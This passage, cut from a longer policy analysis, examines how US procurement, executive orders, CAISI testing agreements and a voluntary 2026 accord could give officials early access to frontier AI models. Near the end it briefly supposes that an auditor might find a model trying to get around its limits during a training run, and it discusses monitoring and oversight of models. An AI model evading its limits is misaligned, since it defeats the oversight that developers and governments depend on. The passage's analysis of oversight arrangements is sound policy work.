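The Pentagon ended its purchases for reasons unrelated to how much Anthropic had told it about Claude. Lin thought the Pentagon wanted to punish criticism, while the D.C. Circuit thought it could not accept a limit on lawful uses. Either way, officials gave up regular access to one of the leading companies' models over a contract dispute.

The Mythos briefings show that such a break doesn't have to cut off all information. But Anthropic chose to give them, and no reporting rule would have stopped it from briefing nobody after the ban. Mythos also gave both sides an unusually strong reason to talk, because a model that finds software flaws can help defend government networks or attack them. The White House might have been less interested in a company with a less immediately useful model.

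The opposite argument is that a supplier that depends on government business will tell officials more in order to keep it. Anthropic estimated that the ban, if it stood, would cost it 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and several billion dollars in 2026. Its free help with Mythos may have been partly an attempt to win the government back. Other suppliers saw what happened and may now be quicker to agree to a meeting or a test.

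That influence is limited, because a company as large as Anthropic can survive without the Pentagon. Anthropic went public on 19 November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion, while still excluded from Pentagon contracts.

Fear of losing government business could also make suppliers less candid. During the negotiations, Anthropic gave the Pentagon safety information, such as its view that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. Michael's memo cited an executive's questions about an operation as a mark against Anthropic. An engineer at another supplier who doubts that a model suits a mission might now keep quiet. In a brief to Lin's court, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the measures could chill "professional debate" about the dangers of AI. Anthropic has told the D.C. Circuit that the court's ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing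 Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Neither the employees nor Anthropic is neutral, and no supplier has publicly admitted to holding anything back.

OpenAI's experience suggests that a supplier can set limits and keep its contracts. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts bar mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons (Broadband Breakfast, *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Other companies might conclude that they can raise such concerns if they do so privately. Pentagon officials might then hear the concerns, but Congress and the public probably would not.

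## Can purchasing power make voluntary pre-release testing compulsory?

When the Pentagon stopped buying from Anthropic, the company kept a separate agreement that lets the Commerce Department test its models before release. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI have similar agreements, and all five companies signed voluntarily. Jessica Tillipman, an associate dean for procurement law at George Washington University, argues that agencies could make such testing compulsory in practice by favouring suppliers that take part. Agencies have the means to do this, but no public federal contract is known to require such testing. Even if contracts did require it, officials would probably see a model only after the company had trained it.

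### What the companies agreed with CAISI

CAISI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and got its current name under Trump. It announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On 5 May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the administration's priorities.

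Under these agreements, government evaluators can test a model before and after its public release. Companies often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Evaluators can then measure hacking skills that an ordinary chatbot would refuse to show. Most agencies that buy an ordinary chatbot cannot measure those skills.

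Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, where evaluators can presumably use secret information about foreign hackers' methods.

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models, though it did not say how many. About a week after Trump signed his June order on frontier models, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop reporting publicly on its assessments while they implemented the order. Tillipman, who relays the report, adds that testing continued internally. The government therefore kept learning about unreleased models, but outsiders lost a way to judge how good the tests were.

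CAISI's testing is separate from procurement. Its staff study the model, while a buyer acquires it for an agency's own work. A company can sign an agreement with CAISI without selling anything to the government, and vice versa. Because CAISI isn't a customer, it would have no payment to withhold and no contract to end for default if a company stopped cooperating.

CAISI's position is fairly weak. In May it still had no permanent basis in law, and bills to provide one had not passed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. It had also just lost its director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and the Washington Post reported that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic.

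### The June 2026 order, step by step

Trump almost signed an earlier version of the order in May. The White House had invited technology executives to a ceremony but cancelled it a few hours before, reportedly after phone calls from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. That draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model before other partners got it, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Twelve days after the cancelled ceremony, Trump signed a version that allowed 30 days.

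The signed text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a process with these steps:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified benchmark for "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold on it.
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model "under development" passes the threshold.
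3. The NSA director decides, after consulting White House and cybersecurity officials. A model that passes becomes a "covered frontier model".
4. The developer may give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals.

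The benchmark measures only cyber abilities. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would apparently not be covered, although CAISI's evaluations include biological and chemical weapons.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If a company gave partners the model a month before general release, officials could have it up to 60 days before the public, twice as long as in the earlier worked example. Even so, company staff in that example would have been using the model for a month when officials first saw it.

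Section 3(c) of the order provides that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so a developer can skip every step and still release its model. This rules out an approval system like that of the FDA, the agency that approves medicines. Some officials had compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Section 5(c) adds that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer that disagrees with a designation cannot use the order to challenge it.

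Tillipman points out that the NSA director can designate a model without a request from the developer. Once a model is on sale, the NSA could presumably buy access and run the benchmark on its own, but before release it needs the developer's help.

### Three ways to make testing a condition of sale

OpenAI promised within days to give the government early access, and its chief executive wrote that the order "gets the balance right". Tillipman offers several reasons why companies welcomed an order that could not bind them. Officials had not yet written the terms, so the companies could help shape them, and a working voluntary system is a good argument against a compulsory one. The companies were also federal suppliers that had watched what happened to Anthropic, and an agency can decide what to buy without having the power to license products.

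Congress could first pass a law that lets agencies buy frontier models only from developers that submit covered models for testing. The order's disclaimer would not prevent this, because it limits only what that section of the order authorises.

The president could get a similar result without Congress by issuing an order. The Office of Management and Budget would turn it into a memorandum for buyers, and agencies would then write contract clauses or temporarily depart from the usual purchasing rules. Trump's order on "woke AI" has already become a contract clause at the Energy Department this way.

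Tillipman's third way needs only a contracting officer, who can make participation a minimum condition (in her terms, a "floor") or give credit for it when comparing bids (a "discriminator"). Suppose an agency scores bids for a cybersecurity tool out of 100 and reserves 10 points for pre-release testing. A company that took part in testing and scores 80 on everything else finishes with 90. It beats a rival that has a better product and scores 85 but did not take part.

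The rival will probably submit its models for testing before the next competition, even though nobody ordered it to. Once every serious bidder takes part, the 10 points for taking part no longer separate them, and the agency can make participation a minimum condition without losing a supplier.

The pressure can also reach a developer that has no federal contract, because an integrator that wants the 10 points will ask the company whose model it uses to take part. Some of the leverage may come from private customers too. Axios reported that after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, the company's lawyer told a court in March that at least 100 customers, from drug makers to financial technology firms, had asked to pause or cancel their contracts. But a designation is much harsher than the loss of a few points, so this case probably overstates the effect of an ordinary purchasing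 preference.

Agencies have their own reasons to rely on a central test. Their purchasing staff cannot measure whether a model is dangerously good at hacking, and they do not want to have chosen one that later causes a breach. The June order also told CISA to help agencies, states and operators of critical infrastructure get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate, so a developer that takes part in testing may gain new customers this way.

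### How well the precedents fit

Tillipman supports her argument with three earlier purchasing rules. Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act made agencies buy technology that people with disabilities can use. FedRAMP is the government's security review for cloud services. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) checks how well defence contractors protect sensitive information.

| Rule | How it began | How it took hold | Difference from pre-release testing |
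|---|---|---|---|
| Section 508 | An act of Congress | Suppliers documented that they complied, and other buyers began to ask for the same documents | The covered-model process has no statute |
| FedRAMP | Guidance from the budget office | It became a practical requirement for selling cloud services to agencies, and Congress later wrote it into law | The baseline is public |
| CMMC | A 2010 executive order on handling sensitive information | The Pentagon built a certification on it and put a clause in its contracts | Industry narrowed it and delayed it for years |

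FedRAMP is the closest match. It began as policy, and agencies treated it as a requirement before Congress did. Section 508 is better evidence that federal purchasing can change the products private customers buy. Suppliers found it cheaper to build accessibility into everything than to keep a separate federal version. A company that set up secure access for government testers might likewise reuse the procedure for each new model. CMMC took at least a decade to get from the original order to a contract clause, while AI companies release new models every few months.

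All three rules protect something the buyer needs from what it is buying. Blind employees have to be able to use the software, and an agency's data has to be safe in the supplier's cloud. An agency that wants a chatbot to draft letters gains less from knowing that the NSA tested the chatbot's hacking skills before release. Tillipman says that when judging whether a supplier is responsible, a contracting officer may consider participation in testing if it bears on matters such as security or performance. That would be easier to justify for a Pentagon cyber tool than for a chatbot that drafts letters.

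A cloud company that lacks a security authorization can still get one, but a developer bidding with a model already on sale can no longer offer it for testing before release. The agency would have to reward the developer for letting the government test past models or require a promise about future ones, such as offering every covered model for testing while the contract lasts. That promise would cover products the agency has not ordered, and purchasing law does not normally extend to those unless both sides agree.

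### The memorandum on ending contracts

On 5 June, three days after the order, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It directs military and intelligence agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that "have repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The instruction also covers subcontractors. An agency can grant an exception for up to a year, for example for testing arrangements or sharing threat intelligence, but must report it to two White House advisers within 30 days.

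Tillipman cites the memorandum as an example of policy becoming purchasing terms, and Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) also predicts that its policies will become contract requirements. But those policies do not include submitting unreleased models for testing. They call for faster adoption of AI, reliable and controllable systems, and respect for civil liberties. They also require that suppliers be unable to disable a system that troops depend on, or to alter it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* reports that the termination clause is widely seen as a response to the Pentagon's fight with Anthropic.

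An official might argue that a company that refuses pre-release testing is keeping advanced models from national security staff, who are supposed to get them "without delay". A supplier that delivered its model on release day could reasonably reply that it had caused no delay. If agencies do write the policy on alterations into contracts, they should at least learn of changes to models they already use, including improvements that GSA's seven-day notice would miss.

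The memorandum may even discourage buyers from adding a testing condition. Ward & Berry's *Harden It or Ship It?* describes the memorandum and the June order as giving companies and agencies competing instructions. Trump told the agencies to revise their purchasing by early October so that they could quickly bring in the newest models from several suppliers. A purchasing officer who has to meet that goal has little reason to exclude a supplier for skipping a voluntary test.

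### Bargaining, lawsuits and a secret threshold

Suppliers push back on new terms. Companies got GSA to cut back its AI clause, and the industry got a shorter testing window in the June order. Contractors have also challenged the administration's certification rules on diversity programmes in court. Tillipman accepts all this but says that contractors who fight over terms "rarely walk away from the customer". The D.C. Circuit's September ruling, issued after she wrote, strengthens her case because it let the Pentagon exclude a supplier that had refused a contract term.

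The secret threshold is a bigger problem for a buyer. A contracting officer could give bidders points for taking part in testing, but a small developer has no way to tell whether its model meets the threshold. A losing bidder can protest the published terms of a competition, but perhaps not the classified benchmark behind them. Tillipman thinks the test questions should stay secret, because companies would otherwise train their models to pass, but she objects to hiding the standard itself. She wants CAISI to publish a common method, approve outside assessors and keep the classified threat details in an annex from the NSA.

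The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes the related complaint that the NSA director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which do not depend on AI companies for money, and having NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. Either proposal would give a contracting officer something public to cite.

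Officials have also used export controls, a stronger tool than purchasing. In June they used them to restrict Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and they worked with the company on security before the models returned, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The Pentagon had already excluded Anthropic from its contracts by then, so it could hardly have threatened to stop buying.

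### What has happened since August

A White House official said on 3 August that the voluntary framework was complete by the 1 August deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day officials reviewed the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) says the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

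The administration did not publish the framework, although the order classifies only the benchmarking. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to release the framework. He had not done so a day later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

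Outsiders know about the framework only through people briefed on the meetings, who described it to Axios for its *Scoop* (2026). The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either. It leaves out open models, so it would not give officials an early look at the ones Nvidia and Reflection supply to the Pentagon. During the 30 days, the models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and employees would have limited access. It is unclear whether the limit on employees applies to government staff, company staff or both. If it applied to company staff, it could interrupt companies' internal use of the models, which officials otherwise know little about.

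Companies have been cooperating in the meantime. The government worked with OpenAI before the July release of GPT-5.6, and Google gave the government early access to Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber the same month. At the end of September, Google said it was voluntarily giving the government early access to Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, according to Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google’s most ambitious AI model yet* reported that Google would release Argon widely only after testing with federal agencies and trusted partners.

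It is hard to tell whether this record supports Tillipman. The companies may be protecting their federal sales, as she would expect, but they may also want help finding dangerous flaws or fear another round of export controls. If they keep cooperating voluntarily, agencies have little need to make testing a condition of purchase. Agencies would need to if a company refused, but none is publicly known to have refused since August.

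No published solicitation or contract is known to require pre-release testing, and neither GSA's September clause nor the Pentagon's October guidance on "unbiased" AI requires it. A classified contract could require it without the public knowing. Soon after the order, TechTarget warned that testing might become an unofficial requirement for companies with government contracts. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models* expected the framework's force to depend on whether Congress ties testing to procurement or export rules. Congress has not done so.

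### The accord of 29 September

On 29 September, the White House added another voluntary arrangement, a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" that executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed with Trump. Microsoft's and Palantir's chief executives attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

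The companies promised four layers of checks. They would monitor their models during training and deployment for dangers such as hacking and help with biological or chemical weapons. An internal team would check that the monitoring worked, an independent outside auditor or evaluator would assess it, and a committee of independent directors would oversee the arrangement. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the accord leaves legislation for later, saying that it may make sense "over time" to turn these steps into law.

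Unlike the June order, the accord expressly covers training. But the auditors and internal teams report to the company's board, so if an auditor found during a training run that a model was trying to get around its limits, no one would have to tell the government. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the government does not appoint the auditor and that the companies have not agreed on a single method of testing. The accord has no link to federal purchasing either.

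### Finished models or training runs?

| Arrangement | Earliest stage it covers | Who gets the information |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's agreements | Models the company has not released | CAISI and experts from other agencies |
| The June order | Models "under development" | The NSA and other agencies |
| The framework, as Axios' sources describe it | Models as close to release as possible | Officials from several agencies |
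| The September accord | Training | The company, its auditor and its board |

Companies can stay out of all four. The phrase "under development" in the June order could have done the most to show the government what it otherwise can't see, because a company that asked during a training run whether its model was likely to be covered would have revealed the run to officials. At the August meeting, however, officials reportedly encouraged companies to share models close to release rather than early ones. They may have wanted to avoid testing a model that would soon change, and companies would also be more nervous about handing over an unfinished model.

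The benchmark also limits the process. It measures what a model can do, so officials can run it only on a working model. They cannot use it to score a training plan, a data center under construction or a count of training operations. Even if a contract made the whole framework compulsory, a supplier could comply without telling anyone about its next training run.

NSPM-11 gives the government one way to learn more about training. It directs the Pentagon, the NSA and other agencies to form partnerships with willing companies to protect advanced AI from theft, including by vetting staff and improving data-centre security. If the NSA helped to secure a training cluster, its specialists would see where the machines were and how the company guarded the model weights, both of which Biden's order had required companies to report. But a company has to agree to the NSA's help, and it might be more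 reluctant to do so if it expected the information to reach the officials who buy its products.

An agency could also use the accord by asking bidders for their independent auditor's findings and giving credit to those that supply them, as Tillipman imagines for pre-release testing. The six companies have already promised to commission such an assessment, so the request would add little work. The agency would learn whether a company's controls held up during training, though probably not the size or date of the next training run. But the companies might press the auditor to write less if they knew a customer would read the findings.
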